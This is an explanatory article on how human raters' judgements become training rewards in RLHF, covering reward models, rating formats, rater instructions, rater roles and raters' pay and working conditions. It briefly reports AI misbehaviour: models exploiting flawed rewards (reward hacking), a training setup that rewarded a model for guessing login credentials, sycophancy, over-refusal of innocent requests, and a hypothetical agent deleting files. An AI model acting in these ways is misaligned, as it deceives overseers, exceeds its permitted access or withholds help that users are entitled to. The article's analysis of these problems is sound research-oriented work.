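# What human raters' feedback measures when it is used to train AI

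## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use it, or methods derived from it, after a much larger first stage of training in which the model learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. After that first stage, the model writes fluently but often ignores instructions or makes things up. Developers therefore ask people which of its answers are better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people would prefer.

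The judgements come from raters and users. Companies pay raters, often through a contractor, to follow written instructions and compare or score answers, usually to prompts that somebody else wrote. Users come to the product for their own reasons and may click a thumb or heart icon, without pay or instructions. Developers take both groups' clicks as evidence that an answer is helpful or true, or that a customer is satisfied. How far the clicks support these readings depends on the question, the working conditions, what the person could check, and how the click is turned into a number, a step that loses a good deal of information.

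### One click, followed through

A rater might be shown a prompt asking for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, along with two answers, A and B. The rater reads both and forms an impression, which may include that A was easier to follow, that a statistic in B looked doubtful, and that B's last line was irritating. The rater then clicks on A. The company stores the prompt, the two answers and the fact that the rater chose A. This record is called a label, and a label that ranks one answer against another is called a comparison.

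Some rating screens record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, as well as which one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale for this from Anthropic's early work, which did not allow ties. The researchers then reduced the eight grades to a binary signal for training, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater preferred it to the alternative shown, but both may have been wrong.

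Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single number. Training raises the number for answers that raters chose and lowers it for answers they rejected. Once the reward model predicts the raters' choices reasonably well, it stands in for them. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

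### What the score means

The usual link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

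Now suppose that 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 of them choose A. The best-fitting scores are those for which sigmoid(r_A − r_B) equals 0.73, and solving for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are about 2.7 to 1 here, giving 0.99. A 90–10 split would give 2.2, and an even split would give zero. Training finds the gap by minimising a penalty. For each judgement, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. At a gap of 0.99, the penalty is 0.31 for each vote for A and 1.31 for each vote for B. Widening the gap would lower the penalty on the 73 votes for A and raise it on the 27 votes for B, and at 0.99 the two effects balance.

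The figure of 0.99 does not depend on why the vote split. Perhaps 73 raters were sure that A was better and 27 were just as sure of B, because they want different things from an answer. Or perhaps all 100 found the answers nearly interchangeable, and each would pick A about 73 times in 100 if asked repeatedly. Two different raters would also agree at the same rate in both cases, roughly 60 per cent of the time. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to show the same pair of answers to the same person twice. Raters who were sure would repeat their choice, while those who found the answers nearly interchangeable would do so only about six times in ten.

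The formula also determines only the differences between scores. Adding five to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 2 means that a response is better than one that scored 0, not that it is good. The score also combines everything that influenced the rater. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one number, along with the rater's culture and the design of the screen. Developers often test reward models by how many human choices the models predict correctly, a measure that Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy".

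### From backflips to chatbots

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as scrambling an egg. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could also mark the clips as equally good, which the system counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the system discarded the pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

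Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, because people go on making mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Most of their experiments had a true score, hidden from the learning system, so they could check whether pleasing the contractors had also meant playing the game well. The same check would not work for a conversation about somebody's career, because it has no true score.

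OpenAI brought the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. A ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model trained on these comparisons then scored the system's answers to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. A penalty kept the system from drifting too far from its starting point, because a model trained hard enough on an imperfect score will exploit the score's flaws.

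The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their training had aligned the system to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

### Reliability and validity

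People who measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or pain, distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, which is called the construct.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, because it gives the same figure each time you step on it, but the figure is wrong, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the error. If two people only want to know which of them is heavier, the error cancels out because it is the same for both. In the same way, a rater who is equally generous or strict about everything doesn't distort a comparison. An error that differs between the things compared can distort it. If the scale added two kilos only for people in boots, it would consistently put some people in the wrong order,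 just as a rater who favours confident prose would consistently put some answers in the wrong order.

The labels used to train InstructGPT reflected more than the quirks of individual raters. The raters who produced them agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random between two options would produce agreement about half the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed among themselves 77.3 per cent of the time and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters they were trained on.

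However, those figures all measure reliability. The ratings were meant to measure what the user wanted, but the raters were not the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who has only the prompt to go on may misread what its writer intended. If most raters misread the prompt in the same way, agreement goes up even though their ratings don't reflect what the user wanted.

### Where human labels are used now

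Much of the reward in present-day training comes from sources other than human judgement. Where a task has a checkable answer, a program can score it by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Such exploitation, called reward hacking, means scoring well without doing what the reward's designers wanted. The book also acknowledges that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, and allows for learned reward models there.

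For open-ended tasks, developers have also turned to rubrics, lists of written criteria for a good answer. An AI judge, a model that rates another model's answers in place of a person, assesses each criterion, and the training system combines the results into a reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that these newer kinds of reward matter in large-scale training. It adds that a developer might want them because reward models built on preferences, though they work for almost any task, need a supply of preference labels and can be opaque.

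Developers' own documents still describe the use of human labels. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic states that paid workers help to improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). It also says that the grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a fixed rule. In its public notice on model training, Anthropic describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It lists human ratings alongside Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, and says that it also collects conversations that users submit as feedback.

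Google and OpenAI give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model released in November 2025, says the later stages of training included human-preference data. It is unclear who supplies these preferences, since Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of developers' openness, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as undisclosed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a little more specific. It says that vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, that experienced professionals created data representing real office work, and that conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may go into training, subject to users' settings. The summary has no entry for comparisons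 of answers, so this data may or may not include them.

Preference labels remain in use at Anthropic and Google, and probably at OpenAI, but Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Using a smaller share of human data does not close the gap between what is rewarded and what developers want. For example, Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training tasks had rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. After an audit, it temporarily withdrew about half of its computer-use environments from future training runs.

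Researchers also use stored preferences to train and check the AI judges themselves. *C2* (2026) describes a judge that gains a point when its choice between two answers matches the stored preference label and loses a point when it does not. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in alternation, using only pairwise preferences in its reinforcement-learning stage. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers image generation, a model drafts five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, and a checking step revises or discards any that do not reproduce the original preference. These are research methods, and a company's own practice may differ. Some preference datasets also contain AI feedback in place of human choices. But where the stored labels are human, a written criterion that looks like an independent standard was kept because it agreed with a person's choice. If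 raters tended to choose answers for a bad reason, a rubric that captures that reason will pass the same check.

Experts can also write down what a good answer should contain. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment on HealthBench, a set of health-related prompts with expert-written scoring criteria. The researchers trained a small model on 1,204 of the prompts, using machine-written rubrics for the reward, and then scored its answers to 500 others against the experts' criteria. Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did the marking in both stages, so scoring did not require a person to read the answers.

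## What raters are asked to judge, and what the instructions tell them

When a person does read the answers, the developer has to decide what to ask about them. The rater in the career example found A easier to follow, doubted a statistic in B and disliked B's last line. The question determines which of these observations the developer learns about.

### The forms a question can take

When a rater compares two responses, the developer learns which one the rater preferred, but not whether it was any good or what was wrong with the other. Developers use comparisons partly because people can compare responses that they would find hard to score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Most people could choose between two such poems, but few could say whether one deserves five or six out of seven.

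Comparison data tends to leave out close calls. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic let raters indicate how strongly they preferred a response, then excluded every comparison at the weakest setting. Pairs of bad answers cause a different problem, because the less bad answer is recorded as a winner just as a good one would be. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of comparisons, gives raters a "neither response is valid" option for pairs too poor to make choosing a winner worthwhile.

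A numerical scale records whether an answer is good. OpenAI's raters scored each InstructGPT answer from 1 to 7, so two bad answers could both get a 2. But small differences get lost, because raters give many answers the same few scores. In the data Bansal and colleagues collected, about 80 per cent of answers scored above 4 out of 7. When the researchers used the scores to compare pairs of answers, 41 per cent of the pairs tied, versus 31 per cent when raters compared the pairs directly.

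Category tags record some of the reasons separately. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer failed to follow the instruction, made something up, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The rater in the career example could have marked B as containing made-up information, but had no tag for an irritating last line. Each tag also applies to the whole answer, so it does not show which sentence was at fault.

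*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. Some of the researchers went through 200 conversations sentence by sentence, half of them with Sparrow and half with an earlier system. They checked the factual claims against outside sources and rated them from "false" to "true". They did not rate helpfulness, so an answer could pass without addressing the question. After they dropped the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to two categories, about 80 per cent of Sparrow's answers counted as true or mostly true.

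Raters can also write or rewrite an answer themselves. The career rater might correct B's statistic and delete its last line, which would show the developer what a better answer looks like but not which of the two changes mattered more. Writing also takes more effort than choosing, and OpenAI's training data for InstructGPT had written answers for only about 13,000 prompts, compared with rankings for 33,000.

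Some developers ask for reasons as well. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, beginning with a set sentence saying that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They were not allowed to write "I think that". These explanations can show that a rater misread something, but raters write them to defend a choice and may leave out what first led them to it.

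### OpenAI's definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless

The instructions define what raters should count as a better answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave a definition and examples for each word.

A helpful answer followed the user's intention and helped with the task. It used clear language, did not ramble, and answered the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. Raters also had to remember that "football" does not mean American football everywhere. A truthful answer contained accurate information and did not mislead. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." A harmless answer caused no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions.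 Bad real-world advice and unrequested sexual or violent content counted as harmful.

When helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted, OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first while labelling the training data. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues changed the rule and told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. Raters could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, the instructions told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

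Changing which quality raters are told to put first could change which answer they prefer. Asked for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a list of tips and Anthropic's model refused. Bai and colleagues print both answers, but warn that OpenAI had probably picked some of its published examples to show bad behaviour. A rater told to put helpfulness first has a reason to prefer the tips, while one told to put harmlessness first should prefer the refusal. Both would record their choice as the better answer, so a developer who pooled their labels would be mixing measurements of different qualities.

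Ouyang and colleagues explain that they put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. The acceptable level of risk varies between applications, and a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. The reward model was therefore trained on judgements that put helpfulness first, but the researchers evaluated the finished system using a different order of priorities, which they described as "what we really care about".

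OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this took too much guesswork about how somebody would use the text. Toxic text would be harmful coming from a public chatbot, for instance, but useful to somebody building a filter for it. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text alone, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or contained sexual content. These labels measured harm less directly, since a violent scene may be harmless in a novel and a polite email may be part of a fraud.

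### Leaving the words to raters, or writing narrow rules

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead let raters rely largely on their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), also from Anthropic, likewise leaves "harmful" undefined, on the grounds that the concept is complex and subjective.

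The group of raters was fairly small, and early in the project about 20 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers chose which raters to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they thought people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not select raters for agreement with one another or with Anthropic.

These raters also wrote the prompts. They chatted with the model about anything they liked, saw two possible replies at each turn and continued the conversation with the one they chose. They knew what their prompts meant, while InstructGPT's raters often had to guess. But a paid worker inventing requests may not want the same things as somebody who needs the answer.

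Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. But it did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful reply, so the conversations drift towards harm as they go on. Bai and colleagues believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend having raters mostly choose the more beneficial reply.

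DeepMind relied much less on raters' intuition. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, each short enough to understand on its own. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others told Sparrow not to offer financial advice, claim to have feelings or pretend to have a body. A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and marked the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" ratings and merged the other four points into two. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies, much as InstructGPT's raters did.

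To test whether narrow rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, raters tried to make the system break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, and the instructions listed the specific harms as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule. On the same conversations, their agreement was 0.53 on whether any specific harm rule was broken and 0.37 on whether the general rule was broken. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

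Raters given a specific rule were also better at finding violations of it. Those given the general rule rarely seemed to think of trying to get financial advice, although it was on their list. A classifier that took the specific rule into account was more accurate too. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it rated the first as more likely to be a violation 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a classifier trained only to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

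Narrow rules made the labels more reliable, but they did not cover every harm. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms outside the specific rules. The rules also reflected the researchers' view of what is harmful. A rater who marks that Sparrow claimed to have feelings is reporting a broken rule, and might not think the claim harmed anyone. The researchers based that rule on earlier work about people relying too much on humanlike systems.

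### What ChatGPT's raters do now

The most recent rater instructions to become public are for ChatGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes leaked guides for the hundreds of contractors OpenAI is hiring to review real conversations. A rater reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT.

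The written summary is useful because it lets a reviewer see when a rater marked down a good answer because they misunderstood the request. InstructGPT's raters also had to work out what the user wanted, but a ranking alone would not show whether they had got it wrong. Even with a summary, the user, who could clarify what they meant, takes no part in the rating.

Project Lily's raters may see a whole conversation, and sometimes a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and in some cases where they live. This gives raters more context than a single prompt would. OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss details or remove too much. If it removes too much, the rater may not see details that explain the request.

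One guide calls for accurate and helpful answers in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to seem less like a person and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell people what pleases them or matches their views at the expense of accuracy or their interests. So raters have to decide where warmth turns into flattery, and the person who wrote the prompt might disagree.

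### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), a philosopher, argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when designers and raters disagree about an answer, whose judgement counts depends on why developers are asking raters in the first place. Coyne says developers rarely address this question, and describes three possible roles for raters.

Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement, deciding thousands of cases as the designers would if they had time. They may provide *evidence* about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise *authority*, representing the public and making decisions that the company has agreed to follow.

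Each role requires a different way of collecting labels. The table summarises Coyne's recommendations and divides evidence into its two kinds. A gold label is one the developer treats as correct when checking other labels.

| Role | Who should rate | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels, or agreement between raters | Usually a single verdict |
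| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | By whatever procedure is fair, perhaps majority rule |

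Agreement between raters is a good sign only in some of these roles. If a population is split over whether a word is offensive, a representative group of raters should be split too. Removing the dissenters would raise agreement but make the measurement less accurate.

Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a religious festival. Its designers consider the joke harmless, but 70 out of 100 raters call it offensive. Both judgements can be true, because a joke can offend people without harming them. The developer should therefore first check that both groups were answering the same question. If they were, the right response depends on the raters' role.

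If the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, the 70 raters have made a mistake, and it would still be a mistake if another thousand agreed with them. The designers can overrule those answers, clarify the instructions and stop using raters who keep giving them.

If the raters are providing evidence that the joke is harmful, the designers have a reason to reconsider, and its strength depends on what the raters know and whether they reached their views independently. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. It may also be a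 mistake to give every rater equal weight. Coyne points to the argument that people in the affected group can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, in which case a few raters who celebrate the festival might deserve more attention than the other 90 or so.

Suppose a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, and 70 of 100 raters find a joke offensive. The designers' own opinion of the joke hardly matters. The developer should record the result as 70 per cent, because labelling the joke simply "offensive" would leave out the 30 raters who disagreed. How well that percentage reflects the community depends on who the raters are. Sparrow's raters, for example, all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, so they could not have represented the users of a worldwide product.

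If the raters have authority, the company has to act on the result even if its designers remain unconvinced. But then it should have asked them whether a chatbot should be allowed to tell the joke, because some of the 70 might find it offensive and still think it should be allowed. Their answers are evidence about whether the joke is offensive, and the company cannot later count them as votes for a ban.

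Paid raters answer to the company, but Coyne argues that this need not rule out the independent standing that the authority role requires. Organisations can delegate power to bodies that then act independently, as governments do with some agencies. A randomly chosen group might have such authority if the company had agreed in advance to be bound by its decisions, but a lone contractor would not.

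Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the extension role. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project in the evidence role, because Anthropic said its goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean.

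Coyne also classifies Sparrow as evidence, because whether a chatbot has broken a rule looks like a matter of fact. This is harder to accept, because DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, prepared test cases with answers they considered clear, and used data only from raters who got at least 75 per cent of these right. By Coyne's own account, testing raters against the designers' answers is a sign of extension.

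Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear whose standards they should use. One rater might apply what seemed to be OpenAI's policy, another might apply a personal view, and a third might consider the public's likely reaction. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters so often disagree. It also lets a company attribute results to its raters' judgement when the company has kept control of those results.

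Coyne's remedy is to ask about each quality separately and decide who should judge each one. Designers could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge factual accuracy, and a representative group could decide how a chatbot should handle political controversies. Training needs a single reward, so the separate judgements must still be combined. For Sparrow, DeepMind chose to add the score for overall preference to the average of the scores for the rules, which gave overall preference about as much weight as all the rules together. Coyne accepts that the proposal does not settle the weights, but notes that any single reward contains such a choice, including one based on simply asking which answer is better.

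### Whether the form of the question changes the answer

If scoring answers one at a time measured the same thing as comparing them, the answer with the higher score should also win the comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen raters scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three.

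The two methods gave different results for 59.4 per cent of the pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of the pairs, about a third of the cases where both produced a winner.

Even so, the verdicts from comparing two answers matched those from scoring them separately only 40.6 per cent of the time. Two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched about 33 per cent of the time, given how often each method produced a tie or a win for either answer. The mismatched pairs tended to contain answers of similar quality, where a small change in what a rater pays attention to can alter the result. In one case, raters who compared two answers preferred the one with more information and found the other dull. Those who scored the answers separately marked the fuller one down, partly because they thought it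 had not followed the instructions.

Different people did the two tasks, so some of the mismatch must reflect ordinary disagreement between raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed this problem in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by giving both tasks to the same people. They asked 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. The students scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between the two answers in each pair.

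The students' scores implied the same verdict as their own comparisons only 60 per cent of the time, hardly more often than two different students gave the same verdict when comparing (59 per cent). Most of the mismatches again involved ties, and opposite choices made up about 12 per cent of the total. Students also tended to disagree on different items in the two tasks. When Dsouza and Kovatchev listed the items with the most disagreement in each task, the lists had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

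Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Their results are consistent with this but do not prove it. The students never repeated a task in the same form, so some of the mismatch could come from students changing their minds. The instructions also asked about "quality" without defining it, so a student could have applied different ideas of quality at different times.

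Another result from Bansal and colleagues suggests that the difference comes from seeing the alternative, not from whether raters give numbers. When raters saw two answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 7, their verdicts differed from those based on separate scores for 58 per cent of pairs, almost as often as the comparisons had.

The feedback format can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it ranked highest. People then judged the selected answers, and Alpaca's ordinary answers, against answers from an older OpenAI model.

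When people judged responses by comparing them, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. The choice of test would therefore have changed which reward model a developer ranked first, but neither test shows which system would have served users better.

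The wording of the material that raters judge can also affect their ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed harm ratings in which prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received scores up to 100 points apart.

### What raters believe the AI can do

A rater's choice may also depend on how well the rater expects the system to carry out what it learns. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver but may be fatal for a poor one, even if a video shows the car getting through safely.

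They make the point with a small calculation. Suppose that the safe option is worth 0, while the risky one leads to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. If the system goes wrong with probability p, the risky option is worth

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

on average. It is the better choice only when p is below one half. A rater who thinks that the system goes wrong 20 per cent of the time will value the risky option at 6 and prefer it. If the real figure is 70 per cent, the option is worth −4, and training on that preference teaches the system to take a bad risk.

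Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect choices, using videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. All three groups then judged 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive that left little room for error and a slower, more cautious one, both legal. After checks for attention and data quality, and random removals to make the groups equal in size, each group had 46 people.

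People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers people said they were extremely confident in, so the effect on typical answers could be different.

In a separate simulation, a simple agent had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The researchers generated the preferences by computer and varied both how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater believed it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, preferences based on the correct belief led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for preferences that assumed it never moved at random. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, the correct belief led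 to a lower score than the assumption that it never did, 1.47 compared with 3.11.

None of this involved a chatbot, and a rater can usually see the whole of a written answer, whereas a clip shows only part of a drive. The nearest parallel is an AI agent that carries out a task in many steps. A rater who trusts the agent might approve a plan to edit a company's live database directly, while one who has seen it delete files might prefer a plan that starts with a backup. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour from time to time while they work.

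## Pay, time limits and quality checks in rating work

Dandekar and colleagues recommend keeping raters informed about a system, but this is harder when the developer reaches them only through another company. Developers such as OpenAI and Google buy much of their human feedback from contractors, who recruit the raters. On some projects at Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data, managers called the developer only "the client" and did not explain what the work was for. Workers who discovered the client's name could not tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project.

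A rater in this position may have to judge as the designers would without knowing who they are. But the rater has a written guide, a target time and a reviewer who can reject the work, all of which can affect the label.

### Who does the work, and for how much

The best-known account of low-paid work for a chatbot company is Perrigo's (2023) *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. It describes workers at the outsourcing firm Sama, who read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a detector for such text. According to BigDATAwire's summary of the investigation, most earned $170 a month, plus bonuses of up to $70 and possible commission for accuracy and speed. That came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or as much as $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target.

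Three workers said that Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama said the figure was 70. Over a nine-hour shift, 250 passages would leave about two minutes for each, and 70 would leave nearly eight. Sama also gave a higher range for take-home pay, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets. The workers were sorting text into categories of harm, not choosing between chatbot answers, but the developer was already using a contractor, and pay was tied to both speed and accuracy.

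Piece rates remain common in poorer countries. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. It also reports that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, pays about one cent for some tasks that can take hours. Scale AI says its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, which is hard to reconcile with paying one cent for a task that can take hours.

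Some US raters of Google's Gemini models work for a contractor called GlobalLogic. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025) from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters. In April 2025, GlobalLogic employees released a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. AFP reports that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people that September, after several had complained about pay discrepancies. This timing doesn't establish why they were dismissed, but the remaining workers could reasonably have concluded that complaining was risky.

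*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, produced by the Communications Workers of America's branch for Google workers and the campaign group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

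The hourly wage overstates what many of these people earn for their time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

Doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals are at the top of the market. Developers need them as the answers become harder for a general rater to judge. Mercor places such people in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day. Some earn far more.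 The introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, mentions poets earning $150 an hour.

Some people who work through Mercor earn far less than that. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project in November 2025. It then invited thousands of them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

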